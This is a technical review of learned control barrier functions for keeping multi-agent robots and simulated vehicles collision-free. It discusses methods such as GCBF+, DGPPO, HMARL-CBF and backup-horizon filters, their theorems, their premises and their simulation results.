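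With a margin of 0.01, a safe state with $h=0.3$ adds nothing to the loss, while a collision with $h=0.1$ adds 0.11. If $h$ falls from 0.20 to 0.19 within 0.03 seconds, its rate of change is about −0.33 per second. With $\alpha=1$, the third loss term, which penalizes $h$ for falling too fast, is then $0.01+0.33-0.20=0.14$. Training can reduce this term by teaching the policy to brake earlier or by changing the shape of $h$ so that it falls more slowly. The neighbors' motion also affects $\dot h$. Qin and colleagues estimate $\dot h$ from the difference in $h$ between two simulated steps, so they don't need a formula for that effect.

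A fourth term in the loss keeps the policy close to a simple controller that steers each agent to its goal. If that controller steers an agent straight at an obstacle, the loss cannot reach zero, because the policy must either deviate from the controller or violate the barrier condition. The weight of the fourth term then determines the trade-off between safety and progress toward the goal.

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) removes this conflict. It first corrects the simple controller's action with a quadratic program that uses the current barrier network, then trains the policy to imitate the corrected action. A policy that brakes for the obstacle can then satisfy all the terms at once.

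### Which states to label as safe

A valid barrier function must be negative in any state where a collision has become unavoidable, such as when a car moving at 10 m/s is 5 m behind a stopped one. If the training data label this state as safe, no barrier function can satisfy all the terms of the loss.

GCBF+ simulates the current policy for $T$ steps from each sampled state and labels the state as safe if no collision occurs in that time. It labels collision states as unsafe and leaves the rest unlabeled. For most of the simulated vehicles, $T$ is 32 steps, a little less than a second. That is too short for the car in the example, which needs 1.67 seconds to stop from 10 m/s. GCBF+ would still label a state as safe if the car hit an obstacle 1.2 seconds later under the current policy.

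Zhang and colleagues tested different values of $T$ on simulated robots with limited acceleration. With $T=4$, a larger share of robots collided. With $T=64$, all robots stayed safe, but 2 percent did not reach their goals after the same number of training steps.

### From local conditions to joint safety

In the method of Qin and colleagues, each agent evaluates its barrier function $h_i$ on its own state and the states of the neighbors it observes. They prove in Proposition 1 that if every agent starts with $h_i\ge 0$ and the barrier conditions hold for every agent, then no agent ever gets too close to another. The proof applies the usual comparison argument to each $h_i$ separately. A second proof uses the smallest $h_i$ as a barrier function for the joint state.

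The agents need no central computer, but they still depend on one another. Agent 1's condition includes agent 2's motion, so it holds only if agent 2 behaves as it did in training. Qin and colleagues compare this to a contract among the agents.

The network takes the largest value of each feature over all neighbors, so it accepts any number of them in any order. But a change in the set of neighbors can make $h_i$ discontinuous. When a fast agent comes into view, its features appear suddenly, and $h_i$ may jump from 0.3 to −0.1 without passing through zero. Qin and colleagues address this with a theorem for barrier functions that are not differentiable everywhere, but the theorem covers kinks in a continuous function, not jumps.

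Training used 8 agents, and tests used up to 1,024. If an agent's action fails the learned barrier condition during a test, the agent can correct the action with a few gradient steps. In a simulated maze with 1,024 drones, the safety rate was 99.56 percent with this correction and 97.41 percent without it. The rate is the share of time that agents spend in safe states, averaged over all agents, so even at 99.56 percent, an average of between four and five drones were too close to something at any moment. The rate also does not show how many drones ever had a conflict. If every drone were unsafe for 5 steps out of 1,000, the rate would be 99.5 percent even though every drone had a conflict.

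Qin and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to test states where the barrier conditions do not hold, even though the conditions hold on all training samples.

### A bound for the training distribution

How often should one expect such states? Let $\epsilon_i$ be the probability that a new random trajectory of agent $i$ violates the barrier conditions somewhere. Proposition 3 of Qin and colleagues assumes that the networks satisfy the conditions with margin $\gamma$ on all $z$ independent training trajectories of each agent. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every agent satisfies

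$$\epsilon_i\le K\left[\Big(\frac{\mathcal R}{\gamma}\Big)^{2}(\log z)^3+\frac{1}{z}\,\log\frac{N\log(4b/\gamma)}{\delta}\right].$$

$N$ is the number of agents, and $b$ limits how large the quantities in the conditions can be. The Rademacher complexity $\mathcal R$ measures how well networks of this kind can fit random labels. A very flexible network can satisfy the conditions on the training data by chance, so a high complexity weakens the bound. A larger margin and more data strengthen it. The constant $K$ has no stated value, so the bound shows how the error shrinks but gives no numerical limit on the error of a particular network.

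The bound also limits each agent's risk, not the group's. With 1,000 agents and $\epsilon_i=0.001$ for each, it still allows a violation in every run.

Qin and colleagues point out that the bound covers the distribution of the training data, not closed-loop testing, where the learned policy determines which states occur. Suppose the training trajectories come from a policy that keeps gaps of 3 m, and only one trajectory in 1,000 contains a gap below 1 m. The barrier network may be wrong at all those short gaps and still have an error of only 0.1 percent. If the new policy drives closer and half its trajectories contain such a gap, half of them violate the barrier conditions, even though the bound still holds for the training distribution.

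As a remedy, Qin and colleagues alternate between running the current policy and retraining on the new data. They argue that once the policy stops changing, the training and test distributions are almost the same. They don't prove that the process converges, leaving that to future work.

A simpler check is to freeze both networks and test them on fresh data. Suppose a million independent states, each for one agent, contain no violation of the barrier condition. If the violation probability is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which falls to 5 percent at $p\approx 3\cdot 10^{-6}$. This value is therefore an upper bound on $p$ with 95 percent confidence. A run with 100 agents and 1,000 steps contains 100,000 such states, so the expected number of violations per run could still be as high as 0.3.

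Even this assumes that the distribution is the same in deployment as in the test. If some states are up to 100 times as common in deployment, the limit on $p$ rises to $3\cdot10^{-4}$ and the expected number of violations rises to 30.

Testing whole runs uses the data better. If 1,000 independent runs with 100 agents contain no violation at any step, then at most 0.3 percent of runs contain one, again with 95 percent confidence. This also accounts for the dependence between successive steps.

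### One function for any number of agents

GCBF+ addresses the jumps. It represents the group as a graph whose nodes are the agents and the points where their laser scanners detect obstacles. Edges connect each agent to every node within its sensing radius $R$. All agents use the same graph control barrier function, which takes an agent's neighborhood as input.

To keep $h$ smooth as neighbors enter or leave sensing range, a node at the sensing radius $R$ must also have no effect on the value of $h$, and a small movement of that node must have none either. A neighbor that comes into range then starts with zero influence, which grows as it approaches. The network can achieve this with attention, which gives each neighbor a weight. In the experiments, these weights fell to nearly zero at the sensing radius, although no term in the loss required it.

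Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues states that one such function keeps a group of any size safe. Between two changes of neighborhood, every $h$ stays nonnegative by the comparison argument. Each $h$ is continuous at a change, so it is still nonnegative when the next interval starts. The proof does not depend on the number of agents, because an additional agent only creates more neighborhoods of a kind the function already covers.

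The theorem needs the following premises:

- Some policy satisfies the barrier condition for every agent, in every joint state and for every group size.
- If $h\ge 0$ for all agents, no two agents are in collision and none touches an obstacle.
- All agents start with $h\ge 0$.
- The controls satisfy the condition at every instant and change continuously with the state.
- The dynamics model is exact.

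Training with 8 agents does little to establish the theorem's first premise. An agent at a random position in the training area, a square with sides of 4, has on average about 0.34 other agents within its sensing radius of 0.5. In a test with 1,024 agents on a square with sides of 8, it has more than 12. A hexagonal arrangement would fit 84 neighbors into the radius without a collision. The theorem covers such dense neighborhoods if the barrier condition holds there, but the network was never trained on them.

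The fourth premise fails separately if the policy imitates its target imperfectly. After training, each agent runs only the policy network, and no filter corrects its actions. Even a valid barrier function would not protect agents whose policy violates the condition. The quadratic program that supplies the target actions is centralized, and during training it may relax the barrier constraints when it has no solution.

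### What happens as the swarm gets denser

Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, tested GCBF+ on simulated quadrotors without obstacles. They used the same flight space, a cube with sides of 4, for every number of agents and ran 50 episodes for each number. The last column is calculated from their percentages.

| Agents | Agents per unit of volume | Agents without any collision | Agents with a collision per run |
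|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | 100% | 0 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 100% | 0 |
| 64 | 1 | 96.5% | 2 |
| 128 | 2 | 93.6% | 8 |
| 256 | 4 | 88.8% | 29 |
| 512 | 8 | 77.8% | 114 |

These percentages are stricter than those of Qin and colleagues, because an agent that collides once counts as unsafe for the entire run.

Zhang and colleagues report a safety rate above 80 percent with more than 1,000 agents in their own tests. At 80 percent, about 200 of 1,024 agents collide at some point. Crowding matters more than the number of agents. When they spread 1,024 agents over a square with sides of 32, or one agent per unit of area, and added 128 obstacles, more than 98 percent of the agents reached their goals without a collision. The crowded square had 16 agents per unit of area. The theorem does not distinguish between the two cases, so the difference must come from its premises, which the trained networks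 satisfy less often in a crowd.

A hand-designed barrier function by Wang and colleagues, with emergency braking whenever the filter has no solution, was safer and kept close to 100 percent of the agents safe. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the remaining collisions come from the simulation's discrete time steps, which the continuous-time proof does not cover. But many agents braked so often that they never reached their goals, and the function works only for vehicles that can accelerate in any direction. GCBF+ also handled simulated cars and drones with more complicated motion. Its agents reached their goals less often as density increased, because the simple controller cannot resolve deadlocks.

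### A barrier function from the policy's own future

Both methods need a dynamics model and a controller that can already reach the goal. DGPPO (discrete graph CBF proximal policy optimization) needs neither. It learns the task and the barrier function from simulated runs (Zhang, So et al., 2025, *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*).

Their Theorem 2 gives a barrier function for any fixed deterministic policy $\mu$. In the sign convention used here, it is the smallest safety margin that the system will ever have under that policy:

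$$W^\mu(x)=\min_{k\ge 0} h(x_k),\qquad x_0=x,\quad x_{k+1}=F(x_k,\mu(x_k)).$$

After one step under $\mu$, the minimum that defines $W^\mu$ is taken over the same future states except the first, so it cannot be smaller. Hence $W^\mu(x_1)\ge W^\mu(x_0)$, which is at least $(1-\lambda)W^\mu(x_0)$ whenever $W^\mu(x_0)\ge 0$. The backup value of Xu and colleagues uses the same idea, but with a braking maneuver instead of a learned policy. A bad policy also yields a valid barrier function, but its certified set is small, or empty if the policy crashes from every starting state.

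DGPPO has no model to compute this future, so it estimates the minimum margin with a network trained on runs of limited length. If the network predicts a minimum of 0.1 m when the true value is −0.1 m, the state looks safe even though it leads to a collision.

In the multi-agent version, each agent estimates its smallest future margin from its own observation, and the corresponding result assumes that the observation determines this margin. This assumption fails if a fast vehicle just outside the sensing range can reach the agent, because two situations with the same observation can then lead to different margins. When the assumption and the barrier condition hold, the same function again covers any number of agents. Its value is allowed to jump when a neighbor appears, because a proof in discrete time compares only successive values.

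In DGPPO, the policy learns to satisfy the barrier condition, so no filter is necessary. Let $c$ be the amount by which an action violates the condition, with negative values when the action satisfies it with some margin. DGPPO limits the average of $\max(0,c)$ to zero, which is possible only if violations have probability zero. Limiting the average of $c$ instead would let margin at one state offset a violation at another. When a sampled action violates the condition, the update ignores the task and reduces the violation; otherwise, it improves task performance.

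Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO with three agents in seven simulated environments, with three training runs each and 32 starting positions per run. With the same settings in every environment, close to 100 percent of the agents stayed safe, and a test with five and seven agents gave similar results. In a transport task, replacing the learned function with the immediate safety margin lowered the safety rate by about 15 percent. This supports the theory, since the immediate margin does not account for collisions that are already unavoidable. They acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the condition is met at all states, which learning hardly achieves in practice, and that they have not addressed random dynamics.

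### Encounters that differ only by a rotation

Two drones that meet head-on are equally safe whether they fly north–south or east–west, but an ordinary network has to learn both cases from data. Bousias and colleagues build this symmetry into the network. Each agent expresses its neighborhood in its own frame of reference, passes the result through an ordinary network, and rotates the output back. For quadrotors, the symmetry covers shifts in any direction and rotations about the vertical axis. It excludes tilts, which would change the direction of gravity.

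Their Lemma 2 shows that if a symmetric function satisfies or violates the barrier condition in one situation, it does the same in every rotated or shifted copy. According to Lemma 3, the search can be restricted to symmetric functions, because averaging any valid barrier function over all rotations of a state gives a valid symmetric one if the original function's set is symmetric. Suppose $h$ is 0.2 in one orientation and 0.6 in another. Each rate of change is at least $-\alpha h$, so the average rate is at least $-0.4\,\alpha$, where 0.4 is the average of $h$. This argument needs a linear decay term and a finite total to divide by, which rotations have but unlimited shifts do not. For shifts, using only relative positions has the same effect as averaging.

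These results all assume a valid barrier function and do not show that training finds one. Their benefit is better use of the data. With 64 quadrotors, the symmetric network kept 98.8 percent of them free of collisions, compared with 96.5 percent for ordinary GCBF+. Adding symmetry to an older version of the method helped less, raising safety from 87.7 to 88.4 percent but lowering the share of agents that arrived without a collision from 87.5 to 83.4 percent.

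### Checking every state

Formal verification proves that a learned barrier function $h$ is valid at every state in a given region, not just at sampled states. The proof must show that $h$ is negative at every collision state and that some admissible action satisfies the barrier condition wherever $h\ge 0$. If the agents run a learned policy without a filter, the proof must show that the policy's own action satisfies the condition.

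Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,s)$ for an input $s$. Once it is known which units are active, such a network is a linear function, so an exact method can check one linear piece after another. Take a car that brakes at up to 6 m/s² and drives at no more than 10 m/s, at distance $d$ behind a stopped car. A network with one ReLU unit might learn

$$h=d-0.417\,v-0.833\,\max(0,v-5).$$

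The function $h$ is not a valid barrier function, even though the distance it requires is never shorter than the braking distance (apart from rounding). Under full braking, $\dot h$ is $2.5-v$ on the piece below 5 m/s and $7.5-v$ on the piece above. At 4 m/s and a distance of 1.67 m, $h$ is zero and falls at a rate of at least 1.5 m/s whatever the car does. The car could still stop in time, but the set $h\ge 0$ is not forward invariant, as a barrier function requires.

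Raising the first coefficient to 0.833 makes the condition hold. Full braking then gives $\dot h=5-v$ on the lower piece and $10-v$ on the upper one. Neither is negative on its piece, which proves the condition for every speed and distance. However, the required distance at 10 m/s is now 12.5 m, although the car can stop within 8.3 m.

A satisfiability solver approaches the same problem by searching for a counterexample, a state where $h\ge 0$ and no action satisfies the condition. If it proves that none exists, the function is valid in the region. If it finds one, such as the car at 4 m/s, training can continue with that state added to the data. The added states can improve the function even when the solver cannot complete the final proof.

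A third method combines samples with a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the barrier condition can change across states. If the condition holds with a margin of 0.02 at a grid point and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, it holds everywhere within 0.02 of that point. If each neighbor in the plane has two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity, each ranging from −0.5 to 0.5, a sufficient grid for one neighbor has about 6 million points, and one for two neighbors has about $6\cdot10^{14}$.

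All three methods have difficulty with the size of graph barrier functions. Under the theorem for GCBF+, a single proof for neighborhoods up to the maximum size would cover swarms of any size, but 84 neighbors with four variables each make 336 variables. For an agent with 13 neighbors, the barrier network of GCBF+ has about 17,000 hidden units. A network with $n$ ReLU units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive units, although many never occur. The attention weights are not piecewise linear, so an exact ReLU method would first have to bound them. The proof must also include the policies of the neighbors, which react to neighbors of their own.

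Zhang and colleagues consider it "difficult, if not impossible" to verify their networks in this way. They cite a proof that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The networks learned by DGPPO and the symmetric method are also candidate barrier functions. For all three methods, the theorem applies to a function that training tries to find, and the evidence that training has come close is the share of agents that stay safe in simulation.

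### While the function is still changing

None of these methods keeps agents safe during training, so the training should be done in a simulator. Learning where $h$ should be negative requires examples of collisions, and Qin and colleagues let agents follow random policies 5 percent of the time while collecting data. DGPPO also learns from actions that violate the barrier condition.

Even if every intermediate barrier function were valid, an update could leave the agents without a guarantee. For example, if the old function is 0.1 at the current state and the new one is −0.05, the agents are inside the old certified set but outside the new one, so the invariance proof for the new function does not apply to them. They can continue with the old function and a policy that satisfies its condition until they reach a state where the new function is also nonnegative, or until the episode ends and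 the next one can start inside the new set.

Every update to the barrier function would then need its own proof of validity before agents could rely on it. GCBF+ trains for 1,000 steps in about three hours, so a verifier that takes an hour per network would add about six weeks. A team that has to train on real vehicles can avoid this delay by verifying one barrier function beforehand and keeping it fixed in a filter while only the policy learns.

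## Simulation experiments

Several teams have trained agents in a simulator behind a hand-designed barrier filter and counted the remaining failures. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues make the broadest claim for such a method in *HMARL-CBF*, saying that it enforces pointwise safety during both training and execution. They repeat the claim in their 2025 slides, *A Safety Guaranteed Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach*. In their tests, 1 to 7 percent of vehicles failed to reach their destinations.

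### Driving skills with a built-in filter

HMARL-CBF splits driving into two levels. A high-level policy gives each vehicle one of five skills: cruising, speeding up, slowing down, or changing lanes to the left or right. A low-level controller carries out the skill by solving a quadratic program at every step. Barrier constraints in this program keep the vehicle away from other vehicles, toll booths and the edges of the road. Softer constraints guide it toward the speed and heading that the skill requires. A neural network sets the program's parameters, such as how fast a safety margin may shrink, and is trained at the same time as the high-level policy. Because the quadratic program is part of the policy, there is no version without this safety filter to evaluate.

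Theorem 5.1 of Ahmad and colleagues states that the vehicles are safe if they satisfy the barrier constraints. The two-sentence proof assumes that every safety constraint holds at the start and then applies the standard invariance theorem. It does not show that the quadratic program always has a solution.

Whether a solution exists depends on the barrier function. Ahmad and colleagues require a distance $r(v)$ between vehicles that increases with the vehicle's own speed $v$. With $\Delta$ as the actual distance, the barrier function is

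$$h=\Delta^2-r(v)^2 .$$

When a car drives toward a stopped one, $\Delta$ shrinks at the rate $v$. Braking at the maximum rate $b$ makes the required distance $r(v)$ shrink at the rate $b\,r'(v)$, so at $h=0$ the condition has a solution only if $b\,r'(v)\ge v$. If $r(v)$ is 5 m plus the distance covered in one second, and $b=6$ m/s², the required distance shrinks at 6 m/s at most. A car at 10 m/s can then reach a state where no permitted braking satisfies the condition. With $r(v)=5+v^2/12$, full braking satisfies it at every speed.

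That choice works for stationary obstacles but not for approaching vehicles. Suppose car 1 has stopped and car 2 is 5.1 m away, approaching at 1 m/s. Car 2 still has a positive margin and can stop in time, so neither car is in danger. For car 1, however, $h$ is 1.01 m² and falls by 10.2 m² per second, while the condition with $\alpha=1$ per second allows a decrease of only 1.01 m² per second. Car 1 cannot brake any further, so its program has no solution unless the car can reverse.

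The learned parameters reintroduce the problem of a time-varying barrier function, because the network also adjusts the size of the safety region around a vehicle. If the network raises the required distance from 5 to 6 m while another car is 5.5 m away, $h$ becomes negative without either car moving.

### Success rates in five traffic settings

Ahmad and colleagues tested HMARL-CBF in the driving simulator MetaDrive. For each setting and algorithm, they trained with five random seeds and ran five episodes per seed, for 25 in total. Their main measure is the success rate, the share of vehicles entering the simulation that reach their destinations. A new vehicle replaces each one that arrives or fails.

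| Setting | Vehicles in training | HMARL-CBF (four versions) | CoPo | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 15 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Intersection | 30 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Roundabout | 30 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Bottleneck | 25 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Tollgate | 40 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CoPo is a cooperative learning method without safety constraints, while MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO limit average cost. None of the three uses a filter or a vehicle model. The comparison is good evidence that a filter with an approximate model prevents many more failures than penalties or cost limits do, but it does not confirm the theorem, which rules out all crashes.

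The evidence for safety during training is a set of curves showing the same success rate. The curves start close to 100 percent, so the filter already works well when the policy has learned little. But such a rate still allows occasional crashes.

### Why some vehicles failed

A vehicle fails if it crashes or leaves the road. Ahmad and colleagues also mention vehicles that get stuck and time out, which lowers the success rate without violating any safety constraint. They do not break the failures down by cause.

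One test shows that at least some failures were constraint violations. When Ahmad and colleagues narrowed the lanes at the intersection from 3.5 to 3.25 m, the success rate fell from 0.97 to 0.90. They attribute the drop to vehicles that got stuck while changing lanes or hit the road boundary. The filter has a constraint against hitting the boundary, so at least one premise of the theorem must have been false.

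The dynamics model is an obvious suspect. The filter uses a bicycle model, which represents each axle by a single wheel, while the simulator computes motion with the PyBullet physics engine. Ahmad and colleagues point out this difference and suggest robust barrier functions for uncertain models, but they do not report how large the prediction errors were. Other premises may also have failed:

| Premise | How it may have failed | What would reveal it |
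|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | The simulated car brakes or turns less than predicted | Predicted and actual positions after each step |
| Solvable filter problem | Two neighbors require conflicting accelerations | Share of steps without a solution |
| Safe start | A vehicle appears, or comes into sensor range, too close to another | The margin when each constraint first applies |
| Continuous control | The controller updates its command only every 0.2 seconds | The margin between updates |
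| Predictable neighbors | A neighbor crashes and stops instantly | The neighbors' accelerations |

The success rate does not distinguish between these causes. One failure can also lead to others, because a crashed vehicle stays in place for two seconds and any vehicle that hits it fails too.

Conflicts between constraints should become more common in dense traffic. Choi and colleagues note that barrier functions give rigorous guarantees when only a few robots interact. Yet with 20, 30 and 40 vehicles at the intersection, the success rates were 0.955, 0.97 and 0.94. These rates differ too little to show clearly that crowding caused most failures, although vehicles drove more slowly in dense traffic.

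Further evidence comes from tests in which Ahmad and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Merging | Intersection | Roundabout | Bottleneck | Tollgate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Random choice of skills | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Road-boundary constraints randomly switched off | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
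| Fixed filter parameters | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skills without barrier constraints | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constraint-dropout test removed each road-boundary constraint with probability one half but kept the constraints between vehicles. Success fell in every setting, so the road-boundary constraints matter. Skills without any barrier constraints failed almost completely.

Choosing skills at random leaves every barrier constraint in place, so if the premises of the safety guarantee held, a bad choice could delay vehicles but not make them crash. About a third of the vehicles at the roundabout still failed. The average episode also became about 50 percent longer, which suggests that many vehicles got stuck, but the data do not rule out crashes. Fixing the parameters also left the barrier constraints in place but reduced success to zero in four settings, and it is again unclear whether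 the vehicles got stuck or crashed.

Ahmad and colleagues state in their paper's checklist that they discuss limitations in the conclusion and the appendix. But the conclusion mentions only future extensions, and the appendix describes the simpler vehicle model but not what happens when the quadratic program has no solution.

### Filters on deliberately unsafe policies

Xu and colleagues tested whether their backup-horizon filter, which simulates braking until every vehicle stops, can control bad policies. They stopped training after 100 of 500 iterations to get ten policies that drove fast and collided often. They report separately how often vehicles collide and how often a filter loses its guarantee.

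Policies trained with a better reward would still have needed a filter. The best fully trained policies, whose reward was based on the backup maneuver, collided 0.05 times per kilometer on their training map but 0.59 times on an unfamiliar one. With a reward based on the usual one-step barrier condition, the rates were 0.71 and 1.61.

Xu and colleagues tested each filter with all ten unsafe policies on two maps, a roundabout with 16 vehicles and an intersection with 12. They did three one-minute runs of each policy on each map, for a total of 60 runs per filter. Contact with a lane boundary counts as a collision, and a collision between two vehicles counts twice, once for each vehicle. The table includes the number of runs that left the certified set, the states from which joint braking would still keep every vehicle safe.

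| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set | Switches to braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Five filters with one-step conditions | 0.25–1.22 | 60 of 60 each | – |
| Backup filter with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Backup-horizon filter, each vehicle checked separately | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
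| Backup-horizon filter, approximate vehicle shape | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.9 |
| Backup-horizon filter, centralized | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 |
| Backup-horizon filter, decentralized | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step in which the quadratic program had no solution. Two comparisons show that the short look-ahead caused the collisions. Vehicles collided 0.61 times per kilometer when Xu and colleagues kept the exact vehicle shape but used a one-step condition, and did not collide when they kept the long look-ahead but approximated the shape.

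The fixed-horizon filter also had no collisions, but it left the certified set in 14 runs, reaching states where the joint braking maneuver would have violated a required clearance. The vehicles avoided a collision because they did something else or because their situation changed in time. Across this filter and the version that checked each vehicle separately, the worst predicted shortfall was 1.21 m, far more than the required clearances, so the maneuver would have led to contact. Collision counts alone would not distinguish these filters from those that never lost their guarantee.

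Model predictive shielding also kept its guarantee, but it used emergency braking much more often. It switched vehicles to braking 65.7 times per 1,000 vehicle-steps, or about nine times per second across the map, given an average of 14 vehicles and ten steps per second. The decentralized backup-horizon filter switched a vehicle to braking about once every two seconds. Vehicles reached their exits at about the same rate under both methods, 1.18 and 1.20 per second.

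The decay rate $\lambda$ also did not need careful tuning. With values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the backup-horizon filter caused no collisions and never left the certified set. Only $\lambda=0.1$ noticeably slowed traffic, to 1.02 arrivals per second.

These tests are useful evidence that the implementation works, including its approximate solver and its fallback, but they cannot show whether the filter tolerates a wrong dynamics model. The simulator moves the vehicles with exactly the bicycle model and time step that the theorem assumes, and it adds new vehicles only where the group can still avoid a collision. The theorem predicts zero collisions under these conditions, so a collision would have revealed an error in the software or the proof.

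Even a small model error could matter here. If the brakes were 10 percent weaker than assumed, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s would need about 0.9 m more to stop, which is nine times the required clearance between vehicles.

### Training with the filter switched on

Xu and colleagues next continued training the ten unsafe policies with a filter in place. They trained each policy once on its original map and once on the unfamiliar one. Each run had 100 iterations, with 128 steps in each of 16 parallel simulations, or about 5.7 hours of simulated traffic. The 20 runs covered about 114 hours.

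No collisions occurred in these runs with the backup-horizon filter. Without a filter, the policies collided 2.29 times per kilometer during the same training with a conventional safety reward, and 0.96 times with the backup-based reward. The fixed-horizon filter again prevented all collisions but left the certified set in 19 of its 20 runs, compared with fewer than a quarter of the shorter, one-minute runs.

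Training with the penalty for corrections also made the policies safer without the filter, as intended. When Xu and colleagues switched the filter off afterwards, the collision rate was 0.04 per kilometer, down from 0.89 before this training. Throughput rose from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles per second, so the policies had not become safer by standing still. With the filter on, the share of actions it changed fell from 13.7 to 6.1 percent.

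The starting value of 0.89 collisions per kilometer comes from eight-minute tests. The same unfiltered policies had a rate of 1.39 in the one-minute tests. Because the test procedure affects the rate this much, the improved rate of 0.04 can only be compared with 0.89.

The filter is still necessary despite the improvement. At 0.04 collisions per kilometer, a fleet that drives 1,000 km would have about 40 collisions by this count, and the theorem applies only while the filter is on.

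### A replay of recorded traffic

The last test by Xu and colleagues used drone recordings of human drivers at a German roundabout. They selected 112 periods with only cars and vans, in which 1,264 vehicles drove 115 km in total. They replaced every vehicle with a simulated one that entered at the recorded time, speed and position and followed the same route. Policies trained at the roundabout with the filter controlled the simulated vehicles, and the filter stayed on during the test.

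No vehicles collided, all of them reached their goals, and the joint state stayed in the certified set. The median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. Vehicles stopped before entering the roundabout in 2.0 percent of cases, compared with 13.8 percent for the human drivers. The ride was less comfortable because typical jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about four times as high.

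This replay tests whether the group stays in the certified set when a vehicle enters, which the earlier runs ensured by design. Vehicles entered at their recorded times, even though the simulated traffic around them no longer matched the recording. An entering vehicle could therefore have put the group outside the certified set, but none did.

Other premises still held because the simulation was built to satisfy them. The recordings do not contain braking limits, so Xu and colleagues assumed 6 m/s² for cars and 5 m/s² for vans, and the simulated vehicles braked exactly as assumed. The test was also easier for the filter than the runs with unsafe policies. If the unfiltered rate of 0.04 collisions per kilometer also applied here, one would expect only about five collisions over 115 km without a filter.

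The simulated traffic included no human drivers, which affects both safety and travel time. The simulated vehicles had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating vehicle 1.39 seconds away, while human drivers had the same chance at 3.89 seconds. In one case, a vehicle entered so close that the circulating vehicle had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. The filter allowed this because every vehicle ran the same filter and shared its state and route. A human driver with the right of way might not have braked.

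### Switching the filter off after training

A policy can look safe during training because a safety filter corrects its mistakes. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of simulated disc-shaped robots with a central barrier filter and then tested the policies without it. In the hardest setting, three robots with limited acceleration had to cross an area with four obstacles.

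| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Filter imitation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |
| SAC with filter imitation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| IQL with filter imitation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |

SAC is a common learning algorithm that estimates the value of actions and shifts the policy toward those with high estimates. Suppose a robot proposes to drive straight at an obstacle, and the filter steers it around. The robot reaches its goal, so SAC estimates a high value for the proposal. Without the filter, the robot carries out the same proposal and crashes.

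IQL instead learns from the actions that the robots executed after correction, which cut collisions from 98.3 to 8.0 percent. But because the filter prevents dangerous situations, the training data contain few examples of how to get out of them. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore generate artificial states in which robots are close to a collision, compute the filter's action in each state, and train the policy to imitate it. No robot has to enter these states during training.

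The combination of IQL and imitation had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes with local sensing. The episodes covered one or three robots, two kinds of dynamics and two numbers of obstacles. Policies that could view the whole scene collided in 7.3 and 8.3 percent of episodes with three robots and four obstacles, because they cut through narrow gaps. The policies with local sensing waited instead, so fewer robots reached their goals.

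CBF-RL, a method that penalizes corrections and rewards actions that satisfy the barrier condition, was much less safe. With several robots and limited acceleration, its policies collided in 23 to 67 percent of episodes. Xu and colleagues found that a correction penalty made policies much safer without their filter. The two results seem to conflict, but the studies used different learning algorithms, tasks and collision measures. Gadipudi and colleagues also adapted CBF-RL from single robots to teams, and a better adaptation might perform better.

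They also prove how imitation errors affect safety. Let the residual $\nu$ be the amount by which an action violates the barrier condition. For robots that can change their velocity instantly, with decay constant $\alpha$ and time step $\Delta t$, the margin satisfies

$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha\Delta t)\,h(x_k)-\Delta t\,\nu(x_k).$$

A bounded residual therefore has the same effect as a bounded model error. If $\nu$ never exceeds $\bar\nu$ and the robots start safely, the margin never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$, and a safety buffer $\rho$ of at least $\bar\nu/\alpha$ rules out collisions.

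Training controls only the average residual over the artificial and recorded states. To turn this into a collision probability, the proof assumes that no set of states is more than $C$ times as common in use as in training. For each constraint and step, it then gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{collision})\ \le\ \frac{C\,\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}.$$

Suppose the root-mean-square residual is 1 mm/s, $C=10$, $\alpha=1$ per second and $\rho=5$ cm. The bound is then 0.4 percent per step. Over a 20-second episode with 400 steps, the union bound is 160 percent, which gives no guarantee because it exceeds 100 percent. Gadipudi and colleagues report that the bounds held for the 75 trained policies they checked, but a bound that holds can still be too weak to certify a whole run.

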